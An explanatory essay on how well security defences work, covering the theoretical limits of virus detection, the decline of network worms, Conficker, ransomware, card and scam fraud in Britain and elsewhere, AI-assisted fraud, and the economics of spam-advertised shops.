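Running time limited the method, because most programs are clean and the scanner has to decide when to stop simulating them. Simulating each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but the scanner would be too slow for ordinary users. A scanner that stopped after 15 instructions would miss any virus that began with a long series of pointless ones. Nachenberg considered the polymorphic problem under control but thought the wider contest was far from won. The method relied mainly on the assumption that the decoded virus is always the same. Virus writers later attacked that assumption with metamorphic viruses, which Spinellis describes. These viruses rewrite their entire body in each copy, so decoding them reveals no fixed pattern.

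### Judging programs by what they do

Programs that look different may still do the same things, so behaviour-based detection looks for suspicious actions, such as altering other programs or quickly encrypting thousands of files. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proposed a version of it when viruses were still mostly found in laboratories. His system would record how often programs made potentially dangerous requests and raise an alarm above some threshold. He recognised that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. But a virus that stays below it spreads more slowly, so the threshold helps even when it never triggers an alarm.

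The difficulty is that most harmful actions also have legitimate uses. Installers alter programs, and backup software may encrypt thousands of files. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, each running 1,000 programs a day, and its detector wrongly flags one harmless program in 100,000:

- 10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 false alarms a day

If an intruder is active on one computer, security staff have to find the one real alarm among 101. They could make the detector less sensitive, but it might then miss the intruder.

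Behaviour-based detection has nevertheless become standard advice. Kutscher (2026) argues in *M-Trends 2026* that lists of known indicators are no longer enough, because attackers change their infrastructure quickly and write custom malware that stays in a device's memory. He runs the consulting business of Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that sells help with this kind of defence.

### Why no detector can be perfect

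Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without error. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, which examines any program and correctly reports whether it is a virus. A virus writer can then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector reports:

- If the detector reports a virus, the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and the report was wrong.
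- If the detector reports that the program is safe, the program infects other files. It is therefore a virus, and the report was wrong again.

Since the supposedly perfect detector fails in both cases, no perfect detector can exist.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. An infection routine can be added to any harmless program so that it runs only after the program has finished. The combination is a virus exactly when the harmless program eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine which programs finish, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always do that. Similar arguments rule out perfect detection of almost any other malicious behaviour.

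Real scanners have an easier task, since they mostly look for known viruses of limited length. Spinellis showed that even this task is NP-complete if the scanner must make no errors, so no known method is always correct and stays fast as the problem grows.

His proof uses a virus that carries a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and not A". Each new copy tries the next combination of true and false for the letters, and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. Two letters have 2² = 4 combinations, and one of them, with A false and B true, works. Fifty letters have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion. Suppose a scanner has to judge a file that looks like the last copy in the series, with a record that some combination worked. The file is a descendant of the virus only if the formula can be made true. A scanner that always answered quickly and correctly would therefore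 also be a fast way to tell whether any such formula can be made true, and nobody has found one.

Neither proof settles whether scanners can beat viruses in practice, because both concern scanners that never make a mistake. Spinellis points out that a scanner could flag every file built like his virus, whatever its formula. It would run quickly, and its false positives would hardly matter, because legitimate programs are rarely built that way. Evans notes that Cohen's result doesn't rule out a detector that is right nearly all the time. Spinellis couldn't say whether viruses might one day vary so much that any pattern broad enough to catch them would also catch a lot of legitimate software.

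Cohen saw that his argument applied to attackers too. An attacker can design a virus to evade any particular scheme, and a defender can then design a new scheme to catch that virus. The outcome depends on how quickly each side can respond and what resources that takes, which neither proof addresses. Cohen suggested that viruses and defences could coexist in a shifting balance. He recommended a variety of defences, since a single virus might defeat everyone who relied on the same defence.

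Defenders can also restrict what a program can do without first deciding whether it is a virus. For example, a computer can redirect all of a program's changes to temporary copies of files and delete the copies afterwards. The program then can't infect anything, but it can't save the user's work either. Evans thinks that a more selective version, which interrupts a program when it attempts something malicious, could in theory be perfect. Cohen's argument that perfect detection by behaviour is impossible concerns a detector that must recognise in advance which inputs will trigger harm, whereas this version only has to act as the harm begins. Somebody still has to define malicious behaviour in a way that doesn't also forbid useful behaviour.

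### What ended the mass outbreaks?

Restrictions of this kind seem to have eliminated some malware that scanners had only contained. Boot-sector viruses, which hid in the part of a disk that a computer reads as it starts, died out with Windows 95. Macro viruses, which hid in documents, became far less common after Office 2000. HITB's *Strange Decline of Computer Worms*, which reports observations by the antivirus firm F-Secure, links both declines to the new software. Chen and Robert instead attribute the decline in macro viruses to users, most of whom had learned to disable macros. Either way, blocking macros stopped these viruses without anyone having to recognise them.

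The largest outbreaks came from worms, which copy themselves over a network without having to attach to another program. Chen and Robert collected figures reported at the time, including those for Melissa, a macro virus that spread by email like a worm.

| Outbreak | Date | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa | March 1999 | 100,000 computers in 3 days |
| Code Red (second version) | July 2001 | More than 359,000 in 14 hours |
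| Nimda | September 2001 | 450,000 in 12 hours |
| Slammer | January 2003 | About 120,000 in 10 minutes |
| Blaster | August 2003 | About 400,000 in total |

Infections by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. Even if antivirus firms had needed only an hour to analyse it and send out a signature, nearly every vulnerable computer would already have been infected. Writing soon after the Blaster worm, Chen and Robert said that nobody doubted there would be more outbreaks and warned of worms that might need only seconds to spread. But after the Sasser worm of May 2004, there were few large network worms for several years.

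A Microsoft official quoted in eWeek's *Sasser* credited the firewall that Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, turned on by default, along with the spread of automatic updates and greater awareness of the need to update. A firewall refuses unexpected connections from the network, so a worm can't reach the flaw it is designed to exploit. Microsoft had also become faster at helping customers recover, which took 38 days after Blaster and 5 days after Sasser.

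Microsoft had an interest in this explanation. Symantec sold a rival form of protection, so it had less reason to credit Windows, but it reached much the same view. In a report quoted in CRN's *Symantec*, it described a sudden drop in the number of hijacked computers scanning the internet for new victims. It thought the service pack and other measures were responsible, and pointed to the new firewall rules.

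eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era*, written after Microsoft disclosed a serious Windows flaw in 2006, suggests that worm authors had not simply lost interest. Code to exploit new flaws was appearing within a day or two, and malware that used it a day or two later, but no significant worms followed. People were therefore still attacking Windows, although their aims may have changed. Chen and Robert had already noticed worms that recorded keystrokes or gave outsiders control of the computer, and thieves who want passwords have good reason to avoid an outbreak that makes the news.

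The firewall doesn't explain the lull in email worms, because a firewall doesn't stop people from opening attachments. ESJ's *Your Next Battle Front* (2005) reports that eight of Symantec's ten most common threats in the second half of 2004 were worms, mostly mass-mailing ones, but that no major new email worm appeared in the first months of 2005. Alexander Gostev, a virus analyst at Kaspersky, suggested that this was because antivirus products could now look inside password-protected archives and check programs attached to messages. Kaspersky sells antivirus products and so had an interest in crediting them, but his explanation fits email worms better than the firewall does.

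The case for safer default settings is therefore strongest for network worms. The exceptions support it, because those worms spread among computers that lacked the latest updates. In 2005 the Zotob worm spread soon after the flaw it used became public. Schneier observed in *The Zotob Worm* (2005) that even worms using flaws six months old found "huge swaths of the Internet unpatched". WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, spread around the world in 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

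### The computers nobody repaired

The Conficker worm shows what happened to such computers over a longer period. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) traces the worm from November 2008, when it began to exploit a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. At first it could infect only unpatched computers that were not behind a firewall, but a third of computers were still unpatched in January 2009. Later versions also spread through USB drives and weak passwords. Once installed, the worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products. Some estimates put its peak at 12 million computers, according to a news item on Vulners, a database of software flaws.

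In 2009 an industry group cut most of the computers infected with the Conficker worm off from its creators, who eventually abandoned them. Defenders then only had to clean the infected computers, with no adversary adapting to their efforts. Yet nearly a million computers were still infected six years later. In the median country, the number of infected computers fell by 37% a year, and at that rate a 90% drop takes about five years.

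Several countries had set up national centres to warn owners of infected computers, usually through their internet providers, and help them remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others were reinfected soon after cleaning their computers. In many countries, infections with the Conficker worm declined more slowly than use of the old Windows versions it could infect, apparently because its victims were slower than other people to replace their computers.

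Unlicensed software was a much better predictor of Conficker infections. At the peak, countries where unlicensed software was common had about 5.5 times as many infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version as countries where it was rare, after allowing for differences in technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable Windows. A comparison of about 60 countries can't prove that missing updates caused the difference, but it supports the view that automatic updates protect the people who receive them.

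The remaining Conficker infections still mattered because computers vulnerable to Conficker were also vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. Some of these matches may be false because internet providers reassign addresses, but the researchers still found a 6% overlap when they compared the lists day by day.

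In 2011 Microsoft also disabled Autorun, the Windows feature that automatically started programs on a USB drive. By the second half of 2012, infections by Conficker and by worms that used Autorun had fallen by more than a third from the previous year. Over the same period, attacks through websites grew to make up seven of the ten most common threats to companies, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Says Worm Infections Declining, but Web Attacks Rising*. Attackers appear to have shifted from worms to websites.

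### Ransomware and the time to detection

A worm's author might infect hundreds of thousands of computers and earn nothing, but ransomware can make even a single company profitable to attack. Criminals encrypt the company's files and demand payment to restore them. Companies can defend themselves by keeping backups, but the criminals adapted. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups systematically attacked backup systems and the servers on which companies run many virtual computers. A company that has lost both must pay or rebuild its systems from scratch.

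Ransomware gangs often leave the break-in to other criminals, who then hand over access. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the criminals who break in increasingly install the ransomware gang's tools as they do so. Security staff who left a minor malware alert until later in the day used to have a fair chance of dealing with it before the handover. Ransomware gangs got in through an earlier break-in of this sort in 30% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 15% in 2024.

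Mandiant also publishes the best-known series on the median number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the median as 146 days in 2015, 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant sells investigations of intrusions, and the series covers only its own cases. Part of the long decline may also be due to ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves when they demand money. The median could fall as ransomware became more common, even if defenders were no better at finding intruders. Defenders do seem to have improved recently, however, since organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.

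Mandiant (2026) links the latest increase to intruders who hide in routers and similar devices at the edge of a company's network. Security software that monitors behaviour on ordinary computers usually can't run on these devices. The median stay was 122 days in espionage cases, and also in cases involving North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs. Some intruders who used one piece of malware built for such devices stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete activity records after 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intruder, they could no longer tell how he had got in.

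Attackers also use zero-days, which are flaws that have no update yet. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 that attackers exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. They see the numbers as stabilising between 60 and 100 a year. They work for Google, which sells security services and makes some of the products under attack. Google's products had 11 of the 90 flaws in 2025, compared with 25 for Microsoft and 8 for Apple, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*. The count includes only flaws that somebody caught attackers using, so better detection would raise it even if attackers did nothing new.

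Kutscher estimates that attackers now first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. Slammer's victims had had six months to install a patch. The average combines zero-days with flaws that attackers exploit only after the patch, so many updates still arrive in time. But automatic updates, which helped greatly against worms, can't stop attacks that come before the patch. Zero-days have not brought back the mass outbreaks, perhaps because a worm would quickly reveal the flaw, which is more valuable while secret.

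### Malware that calls language models

In 2025 Google's threat researchers reported malware that uses a language model while running. Kutscher names two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that send requests to a model during an attack to help them evade detection. A third, QUIETVAULT, steals passwords and other credentials. It checks the victim's computer for AI tools and, if it finds any, runs ready-made prompts in them to search for configuration files.

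A model that supplies new code on demand works much like the mutation engines of the 1990s, and could make signatures even less useful. But the code still has to act on the victim's computer, where behaviour-based detection may catch it. Malware that calls an outside model also needs a network connection, which defenders may notice, and an account, which the model's provider can close. QUIETVAULT may avoid both problems by using tools that the victim has already installed.

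Mandiant's investigations gave little sign that such malware was more successful. Kutscher writes that the company doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and technical failures. Google sells both AI models and AI-based defences, so it has reasons to play the danger both down and up. Kutscher's judgement is about the causes of breaches in general, and nobody at Mandiant compared similar malware with and without a model. Investigators are also most likely to miss malware that evades detection well. A judgement about 2025 doesn't cover later models, or intrusions that AI agents carry out themselves.

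Most attackers in 2025 may not have needed the help. Email phishing had fallen from 22% of intrusions in 2022 to 6%, which Kutscher attributes to better automated controls. Criminals mainly replaced it with phone calls in which they tricked employees, often IT help desk staff. These calls accounted for 11% of intrusions, second only to software flaws.

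## Did fraud detection reduce fraud or move it elsewhere?

Fraud detection reduced some fraud and moved some elsewhere. British card fraud fell from 7.4p per £100 spent in 2010 to 5.7p in 2025. Meanwhile, criminals increasingly persuade people to send them money, which card security doesn't prevent, and losses from those scams are rising.

### Scoring a payment

When someone pays by card, the bank has about a second to accept or refuse. Its software compares the payment with the customer's earlier ones and with known frauds, using details such as the amount, shop, country and device. It gives a low risk score to a £40 payment at the customer's usual supermarket and a high one to a £900 order for a phone, sent to a new address minutes after two payments of a few pence. Thieves often test stolen card numbers with tiny payments like these. The software uses past payments that customers reported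 as fraudulent to learn how much weight to give each clue, much as a Bayesian spam filter learns from sorted mail. Customers may not notice a theft for weeks, so the software learns about new methods late.

Banks can't block everything suspicious, because nearly all payments are honest. Take a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 99% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the good payments:

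- True alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- False alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of alarms that are right: 990 ÷ 10,980 ≈ 9%

A bank that refused every flagged payment would block ten legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Real fraud can be even rarer, at about 1 payment in 10,000 according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the same detector would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 1% of its alarms would be right.

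Refusing every flagged payment would save the bank money only if the false positives cost it less than the fraud it prevented. The average British card fraud in 2025 was £158, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects figures from the country's banks. If the 990 frauds were each worth that much, stopping them would save about £156,000, or less than £16 for every good payment refused. A customer whose card is refused may switch to another bank's card, which could easily cost the bank more than £16.

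Banks therefore approve payments with low scores, refuse only the highest and ask the customer to confirm many of those in between, for example with a one-time passcode sent to a phone. They also accept some leakage. A stricter detector that flagged only 0.1% of good payments, but caught just 70% of the fraud, would raise 700 true alarms and 999 false ones. About 41% of its alarms would be right, and 300 thefts would go through. (Criminals have a similar problem when they search for the few people who will make profitable victims.)

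British banks stop about 70% by value of attempted unauthorised fraud, meaning payments the account holder didn't make. On cards alone, the share they stopped rose from 61% in 2016 to 69% in 2025. Attempted card fraud grew from £1.60 billion to £1.93 billion in that time, but losses fell slightly, from £618 million to £595 million. The banks supply these figures themselves, and a thief who tries one stolen card in several shops may be counted more than once among the frauds prevented.

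### Why chips stopped copying

Chip cards are the best test of displacement, because they nearly closed off one kind of fraud and did nothing about another.

A magnetic stripe holds the same information for every payment. Criminals hide a reader in the slot of a cash machine, record the stripe and write its contents onto a blank card. A terminal that reads only the stripe can't tell the copy from the original. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card. For each payment, the terminal sends the chip the amount and a new random number, and the chip uses its key to calculate a code from both. The bank can derive the same key, so it repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. A criminal who records the code gains little, because the next payment will need a different one.

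A chip can't protect an online payment when the customer types in the card number, since a thief can type it too. If chips pushed criminals into other kinds of fraud, card-not-present fraud should have risen as counterfeiting fell.

At first sight, that seems to have happened in Britain. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that card losses rose from £365.2 million in 2010 to £618.1 million in 2016, then fell to £566.0 million in 2017. Payments made without the card present, mostly online, accounted for £409.4 million of the 2017 losses. The table adds UK Finance's figures for 2025.

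| UK card fraud | 2010 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | £365.2m | £566.0m | £594.9m |
| Card not present | At most £273.4m | £409.4m | £423.5m |
| Counterfeit cards | £47.6m | £24.2m | £4.7m |
| Lost or stolen cards | £44.2m | £92.5m | £109.8m |
| Losses per £100 spent | 7.4p | 7.0p | 5.7p |

The 2010 figure for payments without the card is the total minus fraud on counterfeit, lost and stolen cards, so it includes some smaller kinds of fraud. UK Finance has since revised the 2017 total to £565.4 million. It also now gives the 7.0p rate for 2018 and 8.3p for 2017, so one of the two series may be off by a year, but the rate has fallen since in either case.

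Card counterfeiting has nearly disappeared. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeit cards abroad, in countries that still accept the magnetic stripe. But losses from lost and stolen cards more than doubled, perhaps partly because thieves who can no longer copy a card have more reason to steal it. King also points to the growing number of payments that need no PIN. Contactless fraud was £46.8 million in 2025.

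### Did chips push fraud online?

Online fraud would probably have grown even without chips, because online shopping was growing too. British card spending, calculated from King's loss rates, rose 64% between 2010 and 2017, from about £494 billion to £809 billion, while fraud rose 55%. But British banks had largely switched to chips by 2010, so these figures mostly cover the period after any initial displacement. A country that was still adopting chips is a better test.

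In the United States, card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for most counterfeit fraud from October 2015. Between 2015 and 2016, fraud on in-person payments fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100, while fraud on remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents. Growth in online shopping alone would have increased the total amount of remote fraud but not its rate, so the rise in the rate is good evidence of displacement. However, the figures cover only one year, when many shops still had no chip terminals and many cards had no chips.

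Growth in online shopping can also raise the overall fraud rate even if criminals don't change what they do. At the American rates for 2016, average losses would rise from 10.2 to 12.1 cents per $100 if remote payments went from 10% to 30% of spending. Anyone who compares only total losses could mistake this increase for displacement.

American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?* concludes that online fraud was growing regardless of EMV, the technical standard for chip cards, and notes that criminals had been stealing online long before chips arrived. A Visa executive said that online fraud was rising in dollars but not as a share of total sales. An analyst at the research firm Aite said that it was growing faster than online shopping in a number of countries. Both sides of the debate had an interest in the answer, since Visa had promoted chips, while retailers, who had to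 buy the new terminals, had warned that fraud would move online.

Displacement is clearer in Australia, where counterfeit fraud moved from shops to cash machines. Shops switched to chip terminals first, and counterfeit fraud rose for a time because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines. The payments industry required every cash machine to accept chips by the end of 2016. In 2017 counterfeit fraud fell to its lowest level since the switch to chips began.

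Australia's overall fraud rate almost doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 3.8 to 7.5 cents per $100, and payments made without the card accounted for 85% of losses in 2017. In France, every bank was issuing chip cards by 1994, before many people shopped online, so most of the country's online fraud can't have moved online when chips arrived. France's fraud rate for payments made without the card fell from 36.4 to 26.0 cents per €100 between 2015 and 2017, as more banks and shops began checking the identity of online customers.

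Chips therefore displaced some fraud, but the British, French and Australian totals don't show how much. Criminals who had moved online could not keep all their gains where online defences improved.

### Smaller thefts and stolen passcodes

European rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. The customer has to provide two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank conclude in their *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) that the requirement remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards.

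British figures suggest that such checks made each theft less profitable but did not reduce the number of thefts. Fraud losses on payments made without the physical card were nearly the same in 2025 (£423.5 million) as in 2016 (£432.3 million), but the number of cases rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million. The average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Criminals now have to make fraudulent payments on more than twice as many cards to obtain the same amount, much as spammers had to send more messages when filters improved. Banks refund almost all the victims, but many more people have to cancel a card and report a fraud.

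Many criminals get the passcode by phoning or messaging the cardholder and pretending to be the bank. They then use it to make a purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. In the first half of 2026, fraud losses from payments made without the physical card fell by 10% and cases by 19%, following campaigns that warned customers not to share passcodes, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*.

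A criminal who can't persuade a customer to share a passcode may try to receive it directly by getting the phone company to transfer the customer's number to another SIM card (a SIM swap). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026) reports that Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, recorded 4,109 unauthorised SIM swaps in the first half of 2026, five times as many as a year earlier. Some of these swaps may have replaced passcode scams. But there are millions of card frauds each year, so the swaps probably replaced only a small part of the fraud that the campaigns prevented.

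Phone companies had already eliminated an easier way to hijack a number. Analogue mobile phones broadcast their serial and telephone numbers unencrypted. Criminals picked these up with radio scanners and programmed them into other handsets, and calls from the copies went on the victim's bill. To check a phone, digital networks send it a random number, and its SIM card answers with a code calculated from that number and a secret key, much as a chip card does. An eavesdropper can't reuse the code because the next check uses a different number.

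Cloning phones with radio scanners practically disappeared as phone companies closed their analogue networks. This kind of fraud was plausibly eliminated, and more completely than card counterfeiting, because no large analogue networks remained abroad where criminals could continue it. Other kinds of phone fraud survived. Criminals could still open accounts in false names, or take over a number through a SIM swap, which requires no copying.

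### Persuading victims to pay

In authorised push payment fraud, the account holder makes the payment but has been misled about who will receive it or why. Strong authentication doesn't help, because it can confirm the payer's identity without revealing whether someone is deceiving them. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) describes this as a blind spot.

UK Finance has comparable figures on these scams from 2020.

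| UK losses | 2020 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £783.8m | £703.4m | £343.5m |
| Authorised scams | £420.7m | £576.4m | £316.0m |
| Total | £1,204.6m | £1,279.8m | £659.5m |

Scams made up 35% of fraud losses in 2020 and 48% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, unauthorised losses fell 2% from a year earlier, while scam losses rose 22%. UK Finance, which represents the banks, says that better security is pushing criminals towards scams. This explanation suits UK Finance because it wants technology and phone companies to share the cost of fraud, but the figures are consistent with the explanation.

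Criminals also switched to different kinds of scam. Losses from scams that divert a payment by impersonating the victim's bank, employer or builder fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. Banks can now check whether the name a customer types matches the account and display a warning before the money leaves. Neither measure helps much when the victim trusts the person receiving the money. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose from £201 million to £437 million over the same period.

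Displacement could account for at most about a third of that rise, even if criminals replaced every pound they lost on the first group with a pound from the second. Some criminals may also have moved from card fraud, but the people running investment scams may never have been card thieves. Part of the increase comes from fraud committed in earlier years, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise and report what happened, and UK Finance counts the loss only once the bank has confirmed the fraud.

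These scams are also hard for payment-scoring software to detect. A romance scam averages 9.7 payments, usually starting with small ones, so the recipient may look like an established payee by the time the victim sends a large sum.

Payment fraud also rose in the European Economic Area, from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it remained at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. That rate is far below Britain's card fraud rate because it includes transfers, which can be very large. Fraudulent transfers rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4% to €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. Payment Expert notes that transfers with strong authentication can have higher fraud rates than those without it. Banks apply authentication more consistently to large or risky payments, so this doesn't mean that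 authentication causes fraud.

American losses have grown much faster. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, records losses of $4.2 billion in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Greater willingness to report fraud can't explain most of the increase, because complaints rose by only 27% over those five years, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion in 2025, and credit card and cheque fraud for only $283 million. The latter figure understates card fraud, because Americans usually report stolen cards to their bank.

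The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. These organisations can spend weeks winning a victim's trust, and they don't need to exploit a flaw in the payment system to take the money.

### What reimbursement changed

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into authorising a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) notes that many banks had previously followed a voluntary code, and that banks may deduct up to £100. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, but only for payments between British accounts.

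In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered. Across all authorised scams, including those outside the rules, the change was smaller:

| | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of losses returned | 42% | 62% | 56% | 61% | 65% |

Most of the increase therefore came under the voluntary code. The new rules seem to have helped some victims more than others. The share of money returned to people who paid for goods that never arrived rose from 62% in 2024 to 78% in 2025, while the share returned to victims of investment scams remained below half.

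There is much less evidence that the rules reduced the number of scams. Banks that have to refund customers have a stronger reason to block scams, but customers who expect a refund may take less care. Cases rose by 7% in 2025 and by 25% in the first half of 2026. These increases don't show that reimbursement encouraged scams, because cases might have risen faster without it. There was also no comparable group of British customers still under the old system.

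Criminals might also have responded to the rules by steering victims towards international payments, which the rules don't cover, but losses began shifting there too early for the rules to be the main cause. Scam losses through international payments almost doubled in 2024, and the rules took effect only in October of that year. In 2025 these losses rose by another 40%, compared with 17% for all other payments.

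Vendors have offered opinions on this question but no measurements. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Surge 17% Annually* (2025), Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, said the rules had not yet improved detection. The following year, he co-wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report that says mandatory reimbursement is "fundamentally reshaping incentives".

### Voices, video and text made by AI

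The FBI's figures come closest to measuring AI-assisted fraud. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. Criminals used chatbots to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, and made fake videos of celebrities or company bosses recommending an investment. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million.

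The true total could be higher or lower. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved. Other victims may suspect AI when a person wrote the messages, and a complaint can mention AI even if AI didn't cause the loss.

Average losses, calculated from the FBI's figures, don't show a consistent advantage for criminals who used AI.

| Type of fraud | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints mentioning AI |
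|---|---|---|
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Technical support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and similar scams | $40,100 | $30,400 |

Only 135 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, so a few large thefts could have produced that difference. AI's main benefit to criminals may be that they can approach more people for the same amount of work, which the averages don't measure. Measuring it would require figures on how many people criminals approached and how much work that took.

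Vendors publish larger and less certain figures. BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. It also says that criminals use AI to personalise scams and to get past identity checks with fake video, but it doesn't say how much of the rise is due to AI. Nasdaq Verafin, which also sells fraud-detection software, estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud of every kind in 2025. In a Barclays survey reported by LBC, 78% of British adults said that AI had made scams more convincing, but this measures what people believe, and most of them have probably never compared scams made with and without AI.

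British losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18% in 2025, to £55.5 million, and losses to those posing as a company's chief executive fell by 53%, to £5.6 million. These losses should have been among the first to rise if cloned voices were already overwhelming British defences. But the chief executive figure is based on only 197 cases, and American losses may be moving the other way, since people over 60 reported losing $568 million to business email compromise in 2025, up from $385 million. British losses through telephone banking also fell by 53%. UK Finance credits software that recognises customers' voices, although fewer customers now bank by phone.

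## What happens when defenders attack the criminals' income and infrastructure?

When defenders take down criminals' web addresses and servers, attacks usually fall for a few weeks or months and then recover, because criminals can quickly replace what they lost. Bank accounts that accept card payments are much harder to replace. When one software company repeatedly got such accounts closed, most of the operations selling counterfeit software online shut down.

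A filter or fraud detector judges one message or payment at a time, and the criminal loses very little each time it catches one. Defenders can stop far more at once by cutting off the attackers' income or by carrying out a takedown, which means seizing or disabling infrastructure the attackers depend on. How long the benefit lasts depends on what the attackers lose and how soon they can replace it. Researchers have worked this out most fully for spam that sells goods.

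### One sale from message to delivery

On 27 October 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), traced an order from the shop behind it:

1. The link in the email led to a web address that somebody had registered with a Russian company nine days earlier.
2. A server in China directed the buyer's browser to a computer in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express.
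3. The checkout button led to a different site, on a computer in Turkey, which took the card details.
4. The buyer's bank sent the money to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan.
5. Ten days later, the order arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

The spammer only had to get the buyer to click, because Pharmacy Express belonged to an affiliate programme. This kind of business runs the shop's website, collects the money and arranges delivery. It pays independent advertisers, including spammers, a commission on each sale they bring in. If the programme closes, a spammer can use the same botnet to advertise for another programme.

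Most links in this chain were cheap to replace. Web addresses cost less than $1 each in bulk. A seller could hide the shop's real server behind hijacked computers, which cost about $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. Hosting companies that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month. Drug suppliers also seemed plentiful. But a new account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open one in less than five days.

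To see how many banks the spam trade relied on, researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Automated browsers visited the sites, and software grouped those with similar pages. This let the researchers connect 365 million links to 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands selling drugs, counterfeit software or fake luxury goods. They then tried to buy 120 items. Banks authorised 76 of the payments, and the card records showed which bank had received each one. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

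That percentage is weighted by spam volume and depends on the assumption that all of a programme's sites used the same bank. The test purchases supported this assumption with only two exceptions. All the purchases used Visa cards, so they provide no evidence about MasterCard payments.

The trade also relied heavily on a few other companies. One Russian firm had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but about 900 other firms could have replaced it. Few banks, however, would knowingly accept this kind of customer. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, only one of the banks was new to the researchers.

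### What a spam business earned

A feud between Russian affiliate programmes led to leaks of their internal records. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed the records of three programmes with combined drug sales of more than $185 million. The programmes typically kept 10 to 20% of their revenue as profit. The most detailed accounts came from RX-Promotion, which took in $7.8 million between March and September 2010.

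| RX-Promotion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to advertisers | 38.1% |
| Drugs and delivery | 17.6% |
| Card processing | 13.2% |
| Web addresses | 1.5% |
| Servers and hosting | 0.8% |
| Other costs | 12.5% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

If takedowns had doubled what RX-Promotion spent on web addresses and servers, its profit would have fallen only from 16.3% to 14.0% of revenue. Losing its payment processor would have cost much more. Processors commonly held back 10% of such a seller's revenue for up to 180 days, to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who lost the account might never get that money. At RX-Promotion's average rate of sales:

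- Money held back after six months: $7.8 million ÷ 7 × 6 × 10% ≈ $670,000
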